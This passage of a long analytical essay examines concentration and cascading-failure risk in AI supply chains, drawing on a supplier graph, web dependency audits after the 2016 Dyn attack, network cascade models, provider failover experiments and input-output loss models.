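| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Computing and hardware is the most concentrated category on every measure, with models second. The comparison between categories is more informative than the HHI values themselves, which can't be compared with a market's HHI. Each relationship links a supplier and a customer, and if both count towards the shares, a monopolist with hundreds of customers would hold only half the total, giving an HHI of about 0.25 instead of 1.

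Cen and colleagues argue that the figure of 27.6 equal actors for models is a sign of good coverage because it is below the 36 providers they started from. This is weak evidence, since they searched for those 36 names, which were therefore bound to dominate the results. A longer list would probably have produced a higher number.

The trend also depends on the measure used. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, because the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% both rose after an initial fall. But they also report a rise in 1/HHI, the equivalent number of equal-sized actors, which indicates lower concentration. The Gini coefficient and 1/HHI can both rise when large and small companies enter a market together. If a market goes from two equal suppliers to four with 24% each and four with 1% each, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to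 0.46, while 1/HHI rises from 2 to 4.3. Someone worried about losing a major supplier would prefer the eight-supplier market, despite its greater inequality.

### Organisations that bridge communities

Cen and colleagues also divided the graph into communities, using an algorithm that finds groups with more internal links than chance would produce. One contains OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, another contains Anthropic, Amazon and the US federal agencies, and a third contains DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The communities are only loosely separated, since 55.4% of all links run between them.

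An organisation with many neighbours in other communities could spread a problem from one community to another. Google has 574 such neighbours, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459, NVIDIA 443 and Anthropic 350. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA has 165 and the runner-up, AMD, has 48. The leaders in models are much closer together, with OpenAI at 213, Google at 177 and Anthropic at 168.

Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these organisations. That seems right for NVIDIA's chips, though the effect would be slow because installed chips would keep working. The inference is weaker for the overall ranking, which ignores the direction of the arrows and includes investments and partnerships. Some of Google's 574 neighbours may therefore be companies it has invested in that could run for months without it.

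### False paths and missing links

Some paths in the graph join unrelated relationships. In one published example, an arrow runs from OpenAI to Google Cloud, which distributes some of OpenAI's models, and another runs from Google Cloud to Adobe, which uses AI models through Google Cloud. Adobe therefore counts as a descendant of OpenAI, but the source for the second arrow doesn't say that Adobe uses OpenAI's models. In another example, the news site TechCrunch is a descendant of the data-labelling company Scale AI because Scale AI labelled data for Meta, and Meta once answered a question from TechCrunch about how it trains its models.

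The graph can also include relationships that have since ended, because the language model labelled each one according to its status when the document appeared. For example, one record lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, but an April 2026 article in the same dataset describes the partnership as no longer exclusive.

The number of edges is a poor measure of how much one organisation needs another. Reports linked Microsoft and OpenAI through investment in all 48 months, partnership in 47 and supply in 39, so this one pair contributes at least 134 edges. A hospital that sends every urgent test result to a model would probably contribute none, though it might contribute one if a press release mentioned it. About 80% of the edges are each based on a single document.

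The graph leaves out private contracts. It also misses other links because the search method favours English-language pages that Google ranks highly for a user in San Francisco, and documents about deals by the 36 starting companies. The town council in the first section would almost certainly not appear, because nobody announces the purchase of an ordinary office program. Since the graph contains false paths as well as missing links, the count of 1,019 organisations within two steps of Google could be too high or too low.

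### Web audits after the Dyn attack

Internet researchers had a similar problem a decade ago and solved part of it by measuring dependence directly. In October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as twitter.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for hours, including some that had no contract with Dyn. Pinterest, for example, used Fastly to deliver its pages, and Fastly used Dyn.

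Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, examined the 100,000 most popular websites to see how many were exposed through their outside suppliers. The study covered DNS, the delivery networks that serve copies of pages from nearby computers, and the certificate authorities that vouch for a site's identity. The researchers loaded each site's front page and used public records to work out which companies supplied it. In their slides, they estimate that the Dyn attack affected 178,000 domains and tens of millions of users.

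They called a dependency critical if the site would lose the service when the supplier failed, and redundant if the site had a second supplier. They separated direct dependencies from indirect ones, such as Pinterest's on Dyn. They then gave each supplier two scores: concentration, the number of sites that use it directly or indirectly, and impact, the number that depend on it critically.

The two scores can differ widely. Dyn served 17 of the 100 most popular sites in 2020, but only two of them depended on it critically. Cloudflare served 24% of all the sites, and 23% of the total depended on it critically, because it required DNS traffic to pass through its own network, so those sites could not use a second supplier. 89% of all the sites depended critically on at least one outside company.

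Indirect dependence made some obscure companies important. The DNS provider DNSMadeEasy was critical to about 1% of sites directly, but DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, used no other provider. Counting DigiCert's customers raised the figure to 25%. Fewer sites than that would probably have gone down in an outage, since many browsers load a page even if they get no answer when they check its certificate. A wrong answer can do more harm, as in 2016, when the certificate authority GlobalSign mistakenly reported valid certificates as revoked. Because computers store these answers, some sites had trouble for over a week.

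The impact score can also miss a customer whose two suppliers would fail together. In the small example above, the council has two suppliers, the software firm and P, so it does not count as critically dependent on either. But the software firm itself relies on P, so the council would lose both if P failed. Because the formula follows only critical links, P's impact score includes the clinic and the school but not the council. Deleting P from the graph and checking who no longer has a working route would identify all three. Kashaf and colleagues do warn websites about this kind of hidden overlap between two suppliers.

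After the Dyn attack, websites did surprisingly little to reduce their dependence on single DNS suppliers. Among sites that the researchers could compare between 2016 and 2020, 10.7% moved from running their own DNS to using a single outside supplier, while 6.0% moved the other way. Only 0.5% added a second supplier, and another 0.5% gave one up, so critical dependence rose by 4.7 percentage points overall. The 100 most popular sites, however, slightly reduced their critical dependence.

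These results came from one measuring point on the US East Coast. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) repeated the measurements from many countries and found large differences in how much their websites relied on outside suppliers. A national audit of AI would therefore need data from its own country.

### What an AI audit would need

The web study was possible because a browser has to contact many of a site's suppliers to load a page, and an outsider can observe those contacts. The use of an AI model is usually hidden from outsiders. The council clerk's program contacts only the software firm's server, which then contacts the model provider. Kashaf, Zarate and colleagues (2018) noted in *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave*, an earlier version of the web study, that their method misses such exchanges between different companies' servers.

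This kind of hidden dependence could be common even if each vendor is unlikely to use a particular model. Suppose an organisation has no contract with any AI company but uses 20 software products, and each has a 5% chance of relying on a certain provider. If the vendors choose independently, the chance that at least one product relies on that provider is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Only vendors know which model each of their products uses and which cloud or reseller supplies it, so an audit depends on them disclosing this. They would also have to state what each product does when the model stops responding. A product that only loses its "summarise" button is a much smaller concern than one that can no longer open a letter.

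It makes sense to collect this information starting from the customer, because the maker of a popular model may not know everything that others have built on it. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recorded what each product was built from. They used "none" when they looked for information and found nothing, and "unknown" when the information had to exist but nobody had published it. An AI register would similarly need to separate vendors that use no model from vendors that haven't answered, because counting them together would understate the country's dependence.

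Next, the auditors would have to trace each model provider's own suppliers and find out whether customers have alternatives. An alternative can be a different way of doing the same job, as well as a second supplier. Kashaf and colleagues studied 23 companies that make connected home devices, such as lights and locks. Fifteen used an outside cloud, and none of these had a second one. But ten of the fifteen made devices that could keep working locally, so only five companies depended critically on their cloud. For AI, the equivalent might be older software or a trained clerk.

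Vendors may object that their choice of model is a trade secret or changes too often to report. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would address much of the first objection, but the second is more serious. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that companies in an AI supply chain typically see only the parts they manage, and that AI agents may choose tools and services while running. A yearly declaration for a product that uses such agents would soon be out of date, so the vendor would have to log which services the product actually contacted and ask its suppliers to do the same.

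Car safety regulation illustrates what such records make possible. Bommasani and colleagues describe how established rules require a recall of the cars that contain a faulty batch of brakes. When several makes of car develop the same fault, investigators can trace it back to a shared part. An AI register would likewise let officials list the hospitals that use a failed provider during an outage, and check whether one model was behind a series of similar errors at different hospitals.

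An audit could start with a small group of organizations, such as large hospitals. Kashaf and colleagues studied 200 of them in the United States and found that 46% depended critically on an outside DNS company. If each of those hospitals listed 50 software products, the auditors would have 10,000 entries but far fewer vendors to question, because hospitals buy many of the same products.

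## How failures spread through networks

To estimate how many hospitals would lose service if an AI provider failed, and whether other providers would fail too, officials need a rule for when one failure causes another, even if they have a complete register of AI suppliers. Network researchers have developed three main types of rule. A node, such as a hospital or an AI provider, may fail because it takes on too much of a failed node's work, because it loses a partner in another network, or because too many of its suppliers have failed. Researchers can use each type of rule to estimate how many nodes fail, but they need other methods, such as input-output models, to estimate the value of the lost output.

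### Overload

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, start with a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as data or electricity, along the shortest path between them. A node's load $L_j$ is the number of shortest paths that pass through it. Because capacity costs money, they assume that each node has only a fixed margin above its normal load:

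$$C_j = (1+\alpha)\,L_j.$$

They then remove one node and recalculate the shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity $C_j$ fails, which changes the paths again, so they repeat the calculation until no node is overloaded. The result is $G$, the size of the largest group of nodes that can still reach one another, divided by its initial size.

A simplified version for AI replaces shortest paths with customers who switch providers. Suppose four providers carry 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of work, each has 25% headroom ($\alpha = 0.25$), and the largest fails. Its customers move to the other three in proportion to those providers' sizes.

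| Provider | Normal load | Capacity | Load after A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | – |
| B | 30 | 37.5 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 33.3 |
| D | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

B, C and D all exceed their capacity, so under Motter and Lai's rule all of them fail and nobody has a working provider.

The headroom they would have needed is easy to derive. If the failed provider had a share $s$ of all work, the others carried $1-s$ between them and must now carry 1. Each one's load therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, and they can cope only if

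$$1+\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1-s}, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \ge \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

For $s = 0.4$ that is 67%. Losing B would require 43%, losing C exactly the 25% that the providers have, and losing D 11%. With $n$ equal providers the requirement is $1/(n-1)$, so two providers would each need to double their normal capacity, while ten would need only 11% extra. Concentration therefore makes this kind of protection expensive. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of American enterprises' API spending. If spending were proportional to computing load, Anthropic's rivals would need headroom of 122% to cover its loss. This is only a rough indication, because prices differ widely between models.

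The example assumes that all the displaced work moves. If only a fraction $m$ of it does, the requirement falls to $m\,s/(1-s)$, and B, C and D can cope with A's failure if no more than 37.5% of A's work reaches them. Customers' individual and collective interests therefore conflict. Automatic failover protects a customer when others don't have it, but if most customers install it, $m$ rises and the backup providers may overload.

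An overloaded provider can also refuse the requests it has no room for instead of collapsing. B, C and D would then together keep serving 75 of the original 100 units. With the same shares and headroom, the network loses either a quarter of the work or all of it, depending on how providers handle the excess.

But customers who switch providers during an outage may not divide among the others in proportion to their size. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that after one ChatGPT outage, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109%. A 109% rise in computing load would overwhelm any provider with 25% headroom, though searches and visits are a poor measure of load.

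Motter and Lai were mainly interested in how a network's shape affects how failures spread. In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had very many links, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 60% of the others at 20% headroom. At 100% headroom, the loss still exceeded 20%. Removing a random node usually had little effect. When every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even at 5% headroom.

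AI supply looks more like the vulnerable kind of network, because a few companies have most of the links in Cen and colleagues' graph. But those links are mostly commercial relationships, and work does not automatically take another route when one breaks.

### Overload in practice

Redirected traffic has caused an overload inside a single AI company. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 14 July a configuration change sent far more ChatGPT web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, which overloaded. Some users could not sign in or start a session for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. They could reverse it because one company controlled all the traffic. OpenAI is now limiting how much traffic a staged change can shift at once, but nobody can set such a limit when thousands of customers leave one provider for another.

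There is no good evidence so far that an overload has spread between rival providers. When ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on the same day in June 2024, TechCrunch's *AI apocalypse?* suggested that ChatGPT's displaced users might have overwhelmed the other two. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, covering a later outage, found no verified evidence that users leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT. Xinhua reported that OpenAI attributed its first problem on 3 September 2026 to a routing error.

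A small experiment shows how a failure could spread. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested software that switches conversations from one provider to another. Both work for Metriqual, which sells such software. In one trial, 100 conversations lost their main provider at the same moment, and the software switched them to Google's Gemini, whose free tier accepted 15 requests a minute. The software waited exactly two seconds after each refusal and tried again, so the 100 conversations could generate 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The limit never had time to reset, and the switching software eventually crashed.

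The usual remedy is to wait longer after each refusal and add a random delay, so that the requests no longer arrive together. Pandey and Singh report that this ended the crashes. However, their final tests used Claude as the backup instead of Gemini, so a looser limit may explain part of the improvement. Delays also don't add capacity. At a limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need almost seven minutes to get one answer each, however well the software spaces the requests.

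Retries can also turn a brief fault into a lasting one. *FailureAtlas* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a case in which 100 AI agents retried in sync after a momentary error at a provider, and a quarter of their requests failed permanently. The spare-capacity formula doesn't account for traffic from retries. If retries raised total traffic by half, the providers that remained after a 20% failure would need 88% spare capacity instead of 25%.

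### Failures that go back and forth

In the second family of models, nodes fail because they lose something they can't work without. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) study two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same station. The researchers also assume that a node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

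Suppose six power stations are connected in a line, in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6, and six computers are connected in the order 3-1-2-4-5-6. Each station and the computer with the same number need each other to work. If station 2 fails, station 1 is cut off and fails too, which shuts down computers 1 and 2. Computer 3 is then cut off, so it fails, and so does station 3. The cascade ends there, with half the system gone, because stations 4, 5 and 6 are still connected to each other, and so are their computers. If the stations hadn't depended on the computers, only stations 1 and 2 would have failed.

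For large networks with random links, the calculation is fairly simple. Suppose each node has four links on average and a fraction $p$ of the nodes survives the initial failure. In a single network, let $S$ be the fraction of all the original nodes that end up in the large connected group. A node has at least one link into that group with probability $1-e^{-4S}$, so

$$S = p\,(1-e^{-4S}).$$

In a coupled pair, a node must have such a link in both networks, so the same probability appears twice:

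$$S = p\,(1-e^{-4S})^2.$$

Solving the two equations gives the following results.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and loses its large connected group only when 75% of the nodes have been removed. The coupled pair collapses when about 39% have been removed. Just before the collapse, 31% of its nodes still work, and removing a few more leaves none working. Buldyrev and colleagues find that, for any average number of links $k$, the pair collapses once the fraction of nodes not removed, $p$, falls below $2.4554/k$, compared with $1/k$ for a single network. These values of $p$ are called percolation thresholds.

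A single network with a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, withstands random failures better than one whose nodes have similar numbers of links. Coupling two networks reverses this, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

### Do AI services, clouds and power grids form such a loop?

If a grid operator came to need an AI model, the two would depend on each other, because the model's data centre needs the grid's power. Cloud companies and model providers already buy from each other, but a cloud company that lost its model provider would probably write software more slowly for a while, and its data centres would keep running. Buldyrev and colleagues, by contrast, assume that no node can work without its partner.

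If the computers need the power stations but the stations can manage without computers, the same equations give a higher threshold. The computers lose their large connected group when about 60% of the power stations fail, instead of 39%. The group also shrinks gradually, because computer failures no longer damage the power stations. Since most AI dependencies seem to run in one direction, the 39% figure is probably too pessimistic even if the rest of the analogy holds.

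The analogy is weak in other ways. A power station that has lost its connection to most of the grid may be unable to operate, but a hospital doesn't need a connection to other hospitals to use a model. The percentages also apply to very large networks that lose nodes at random. Removing 39% of four large providers isn't meaningful, and the important failures aren't random. Finally, the calculation ignores time. A data centre with enough fuel for its generators can outlast a short blackout, which stops the cycle of failures.

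Coupling can make a system safer. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) connected a simulated 2,383-node Polish power grid to a communication network. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communication link. Under rules like those of Buldyrev and colleagues, however, every increase in coupling made the system less robust.

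Korkali and colleagues then simulated the flow of electricity and let the control centre use the communication network to detect overloaded lines and cut supply or demand in time. In this simulation, more coupling made the grid more robust, even when the communication nodes had imperfect backup power and sometimes failed in a blackout. Coupling did harm only when a power node shut down the moment its communication node failed, which they consider unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) likewise found that redistributing power after the unavoidable failures came close to the best achievable result in many scenarios.

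An AI model that helps a grid operator spot overloads could therefore reduce the risk of blackouts, as long as the grid keeps running when the model is unavailable. If operators can no longer run the grid without it, their situation is closer to the harmful version of the simulation.

### Thresholds

An organisation with several suppliers may cope with losing one but not three. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, represents this with a threshold. Each node has $k$ neighbours and changes state when at least a fraction $\phi$ of them have changed. Watts meant the model to cover fads and new technologies as well as infrastructure. For AI, the neighbours are suppliers and the change of state is a failure.

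Suppose every organisation fails when at least 40% of its suppliers have failed, and provider X goes down. A software firm buys from X and Y, so it has lost half its suppliers and fails. A payroll company buys from X, Y, the software firm and a cloud company. It had lost only a quarter of its suppliers when X went down, but now it has lost half, so it fails too. A care home relies on the software firm, the payroll company and a bank. It survives when the software firm fails, because it has lost only a third of its suppliers, but it fails when the payroll company's failure raises that to two thirds. With a threshold of 55%, the software firm would have survived and only X would have failed.

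A node with $k$ suppliers is vulnerable to a single failure if $1/k \ge \phi$, so it can have at most $1/\phi$ suppliers, or five at a threshold of 18%. Watts showed that one failure can spread across a very large random network only if these vulnerable nodes form a connected group that spans a substantial part of it. At the 18% threshold, this happens when nodes have between about one and six links on average. The network is too fragmented for failures to travel far when nodes have fewer links, and most nodes can withstand the loss of one neighbour when they have more. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives $\phi < 1/\langle k\rangle$ as a rule of thumb for when large cascades occur, where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average number of links.

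Near the upper end of this range, almost all failures die out quickly, but a rare one can spread to the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials there, this happened once, and nothing about the initial failure would have distinguished it in advance. If each provider outage had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing such a cascade, an industry would have about a 90% chance of getting through 100 outages without one. A long record of contained outages is therefore weak evidence that a large cascade can't happen.

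Watts also found that varied thresholds make a network more vulnerable. A few organisations with very low thresholds can fail and bring down others that would have withstood the original failure. This is a reason to look for fragile organisations with many customers, such as a payroll company with no backup, instead of measuring how well the average organisation copes.

The rule treats all suppliers as equal, which is unrealistic when a firm has five suppliers but sends 80% of its work to one of them. A similar problem arises in finance, where a bank may have lent much more to one borrower than to another. To address it, Hurd and Gleeson (2012) extend the rule to links of unequal weight in *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights*.

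A second problem, which weights don't solve, is that only some suppliers can replace one another. The council clerk's program needs a model and a data centre. If it can use either of two models and either of two data centres, it still works after losing one model and one data centre, but not after losing both data centres. Half its suppliers have failed in each case, so an AI version of Watts's rule would have to apply a threshold separately to each kind of input.

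### Testing the models on power grids

Hardly anyone has tested these rules on AI supply, but engineers have tested similar ones on power grids. Many of the grid studies used purely topological models, which represent only the links between nodes and not the flow of electricity.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or by targeting those with the most links, the highest betweenness, or the most or least power passing through them. After each removal they computed two topological measures, the average distance between nodes and the connectivity loss (the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach). They also simulated the resulting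 power flows, overloads and further failures to estimate the size of the blackout.

On average, the measures showed similar trends, and deliberate attacks on important nodes did more damage than random failures. For individual failures, though, connectivity loss predicted blackout size poorly. The correlation was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many failures that cut off under 10% of the generators still caused very large blackouts.

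Which nodes most needed protection also depended on the measure. Removing nodes with high betweenness increased distances the most, and removing those with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss. The largest blackouts, averaging 72% of demand, came from removing the ten nodes that carried the most power. Removing the ten that carried the least caused blackouts of only 5%, although an earlier topological study, which attracted attention from the US government and the press, had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be especially damaging.

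The rankings of AI companies by degree and betweenness in the previous section may be useful for choosing which companies to examine first, but they can't show which company's failure would do the most harm. To judge that, an analyst needs to know how much work each company handles and where that work would go if the company failed.

Hines and colleagues compared topological measures with another simulation, not with real blackouts. Their criticism also does not apply equally to all three families, since Motter and Lai's model includes crude loads and capacities. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues found in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) that Motter and Lai's rule and a simulation of power flows produced similar distributions of blackout sizes. They suggest that the physics of electricity matters less than the shape of the network, the conditions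 for overload and the rules for how overloaded lines fail.

The two findings are compatible. A model can correctly predict how often large blackouts happen but be wrong about which failure will cause the next one. An insurer estimating total losses might need only the frequency, but a regulator deciding which provider must hold spare capacity needs to know the likely cause.

How far a failure spreads also depends on the network's design and on human intervention. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found much smaller blackouts in a simulated grid that resembled the one in the western United States than in an artificial grid with a different spatial layout. Cascades also began with a quiet period in which operators could probably have stopped most of them. AI providers may have a similar chance to intervene if displaced customers arrive over several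 minutes, but automatic failover can move those customers within seconds.

### What data would be needed for AI

For the overload rule, the most important unknowns are each provider's spare capacity at busy hours and the fraction of work that moves when a rival fails. An outage offers a chance to estimate the fraction. If a provider with 40% of the work fails and its rivals' combined traffic rises by 10%, then

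$$m = \frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.40} = 0.15,$$

so 15% of the displaced work has moved. If the same fraction moved after the failure of a provider with 55% of the work, its rivals would need 18% headroom on average instead of 122%. Analysts would have to separate new requests from retries, and repeat the estimate as more customers install automatic failover. They would also need to know whether each provider refuses excess requests or slows down for everyone.

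Measuring interdependence would require a list of dependencies that run in both directions, showing how much function each side loses when the other fails and how long its backup lasts. A data centre with two days of fuel and a grid operator who can work by hand for a week don't form a dangerous loop during a six-hour blackout.

Applying thresholds requires knowing which suppliers can replace one another. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that banks identify the ability each use of AI requires and score models from different providers on it. The substitute would be the next-best model from another provider, if its score were close enough. A gap of 2 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, would mean a much smaller loss of performance than a gap of 10. If several important uses have no adequate substitute from another provider, the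 bank effectively has one supplier for them, even if it has contracts with others.

Test scores alone would not be enough, because a backup can answer without doing the job. Pandey and Singh interrupted 750 conversations and asked the backup model about a fact from earlier in each one. When the software forwarded only the latest message, the backup replied but never gave the fact, because it had not seen that part of the conversation. When the software forwarded the whole conversation, the backup gave the fact in 744 cases. Ordinary monitoring would have counted both kinds of switch as successful, so an analyst who relied on it would set the thresholds too high.

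Analysts could fit a model to some outages and test it on others. The power-grid results suggest testing its predictions for individual outages, including which services failed, in what order and for how long, because a model can match the averages and still get these details wrong. Providers' public status pages give some of the failure times, but they don't record the customers who successfully switched to an alternative. Without that data, analysts can't tell how often a failure could have spread but didn't.

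## Estimating losses across sectors with input-output models

Counting failed organisations gives a payroll company the same weight as a newsletter. To estimate the value of a country's losses, economists usually start from input-output tables, in which statistical offices record how much each industry buys from every other. In the early 2000s the engineer Yacov Haimes, with Joost Santos and other colleagues, used these tables to build a model of failures. Researchers have since applied it to blackouts, hurricanes, cyberattacks and pandemics.

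### The inoperability model

Inoperability is the fraction of its normal output that a sector can't deliver, from 0 to 1. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence Perspective*, writes the model as

$$q = A^*q + c^*, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q = (I-A^*)^{-1}c^*.$$

Here $q$ lists the inoperability of every sector, and $c^*$ lists the losses that come straight from the initial failure. Each entry $a^*_{ij}$ of the table $A^*$ is the inoperability that sector $i$ suffers directly if sector $j$ stops completely. $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse adds up every round of knock-on losses, $c^* + A^*c^* + A^{*2}c^* + \dots$

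Take an invented economy with three sectors: AI services, software operations and payments, in that order. Half of AI services fail.

$$A^* = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad c^* = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row means that software operations would lose 30% of their output if AI services stopped completely and 10% if payments did.

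| Loss | AI services | Software operations | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| First round | 0 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Second round | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| Third and later rounds | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Total, $q$ | 0.517 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

The payments sector loses almost 12% of its output, about 5 percentage points directly through AI services and the rest through software operations. A payments company that checked only its own AI tools would therefore miss more than half of its exposure.

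Multiplying each fraction by the sector's normal output gives the loss in money. If the three sectors normally produce £10 million, £100 million and £50 million a day, they lose £5.2 million, £16.7 million and £5.9 million. The total of £27.8 million is more than five times the direct loss.

### Adding time

The static model gives the loss once every sector has fully adjusted, however long that takes. The dynamic version gives each sector a rate $k_i$:

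$$\frac{dq}{dt} = K\,(A^*q + c^* - q),$$

where $K$ has the rates on its diagonal. During the failure, $k_i$ sets how fast a sector slides towards the static answer. Suppose AI services stay at half their output, and leave payments out to keep the sums short. After $t$ hours software operations have lost a fraction $0.15\,(1-e^{-kt})$ of their output. With $k$ at 0.1 per hour, that is 8% after eight hours and 14% after a day.

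During the recovery, $k_i$ comes from an estimate of how long repair takes. If a sector that has stopped completely needs 30 days to get back to 95% of normal output, then $k \approx \ln(1/0.05)/30 \approx 0.1$ per day. Over the whole recovery, the sector loses $1/k$, or about ten days of normal output. Halving the recovery time would reduce the loss to about five days.

A sector may decline and recover at different speeds. The council clerk's program stops within seconds, but the council may need weeks to clear the unanswered letters. An analyst should therefore use separate rates for decline and recovery.

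### What the coefficients measure

Many analysts fill in $A^*$ from national accounts, because the data are thorough and easy to get. They calculate

$$a^*_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{x_j}{x_i},$$

where $x$ is a sector's normal output in money and $a_{ij}$ is what sector $j$ spends on sector $i$'s products per pound of its own output. The result is the share of sector $i$'s output that sector $j$ buys. In effect, as Sellevåg notes, the model represents a failure of supply as a fall in demand, and the damage runs from customers back to their suppliers.

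Suppose software operations sell £100 million of services a day, including £2 million to AI companies. The entry for software's dependence on AI would then be 0.02, because software firms would lose 2% of their sales if AI companies stopped buying from them. The calculation doesn't include what software firms use AI for.

A variant named after the economist Ambica Ghosh traces losses forward, from suppliers to customers. Its coefficient is the customer's spending on the input as a share of the customer's output. A payments company that spends £1 on AI for every £200 it earns would have a coefficient of 0.005, a twentieth of the 0.1 in the example. In either version of the model, a cheap but essential input looks unimportant.

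Estimates of the cost of blackouts can have the same weakness. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts*, start one of their calculations by valuing an interrupted hour at $0.182 per consumer, which is average spending on utilities. Someone in an unheated house during the Texas blackouts of February 2021 would have paid far more to get the power back.

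Analysts can instead ask each service's operators how much they would lose if another service failed for an hour, a day or a week. Sellevåg considers such answers fairly reliable for operators' own losses, though operators often struggle to estimate the losses they cause downstream.

At least one entry for AI has some supporting evidence. Microsoft's engineers would merge about 19% fewer pull requests if they lost their coding agents, according to the estimate in the second section. Replacing 0.3 with 0.19 in the example reduces the loss in software operations from 17% to 11% and the loss in payments from 12% to 9%.

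### Impossible answers, substitutes and stocks

The model assumes fixed proportions, so doubling a shock doubles every loss. If AI services failed completely, the example would give them an inoperability of 1.03, although no sector can lose more than all of its output. The error comes from adding feedback to a loss that is already total. The same error also inflates estimates of smaller losses. If an analyst observes that AI services have lost half their output, that half already includes any loss caused by failing software, so entering it as $c^*$ counts that loss twice.

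Large shocks also change the buying patterns that the coefficients describe, so analysts who use national accounts often keep $c^*$ at or below 0.1, far less than the 0.5 in the example. *Modeling simultaneous supply and demand shocks in input-output networks* (2021) applied existing models with limits on both supply and demand to the pandemic shocks in Germany, Italy and Spain, and got infeasible results. Even the best feasible outcome, which the paper computed by a different method, had substantial knock-on losses.

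The model also doesn't account for customers switching suppliers. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, argues that the model tends to overestimate the losses it covers and leaves out most of the gains elsewhere, so governments shouldn't use it to decide which industries to protect. Oosterhaven (2022), in *Negative IO Supply Shock Analyses*, makes the same criticism about substitution between suppliers. In the AI example, the gains would go to rival providers. If they took over 60% of the missing work, the direct shock would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and every loss would be 60% smaller.

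Stocks can also interrupt a cascade. In the simulations in *The structural interdependencies of industries*, a 100-year flood had limited effects regardless of how much stock industries held. After a 1,000-year flood, low stocks led to shortages that spread between industries and delayed reconstruction, while high stocks allowed a rapid recovery. Little of what AI services produce can be stocked, because work such as answering a letter can't begin until the letter arrives. But customers can often postpone the work, as the marketing firm did in the first section. The static model counts this postponed output as lost.

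These omissions can cause large errors. Sprintson and Oughton cite earlier findings that input-output models overestimate losses by up to 41%, and that changing an assumption about stocks can double an estimate. They ran three models on three American blackouts, measuring the initial shock by the number of households cut off, by the electricity lost and by the dimming of lights in satellite images. The average estimates were $3.13 billion for Hurricane Ian, $4.18 billion for the Texas blackouts and $2.93 billion for Tropical Storm Isaias. The choice of data alone could change an estimate by up to half, though estimates of how losses passed between sectors were more stable than the totals.

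### Why cheap inputs can cause large losses

Ignoring substitutes makes estimates too high, while measuring importance by spending can make them far too low. There is a good reason why economists use spending all the same. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity $A_i$ changes total output $Y$ in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP, $\lambda_i$:

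$$d\log Y = \lambda_i \, d\log A_i.$$

Intuitively, firms buy an input until the last unit is worth just what it costs. Losing a few units therefore costs them about the price of those units, no matter how essential the rest are.

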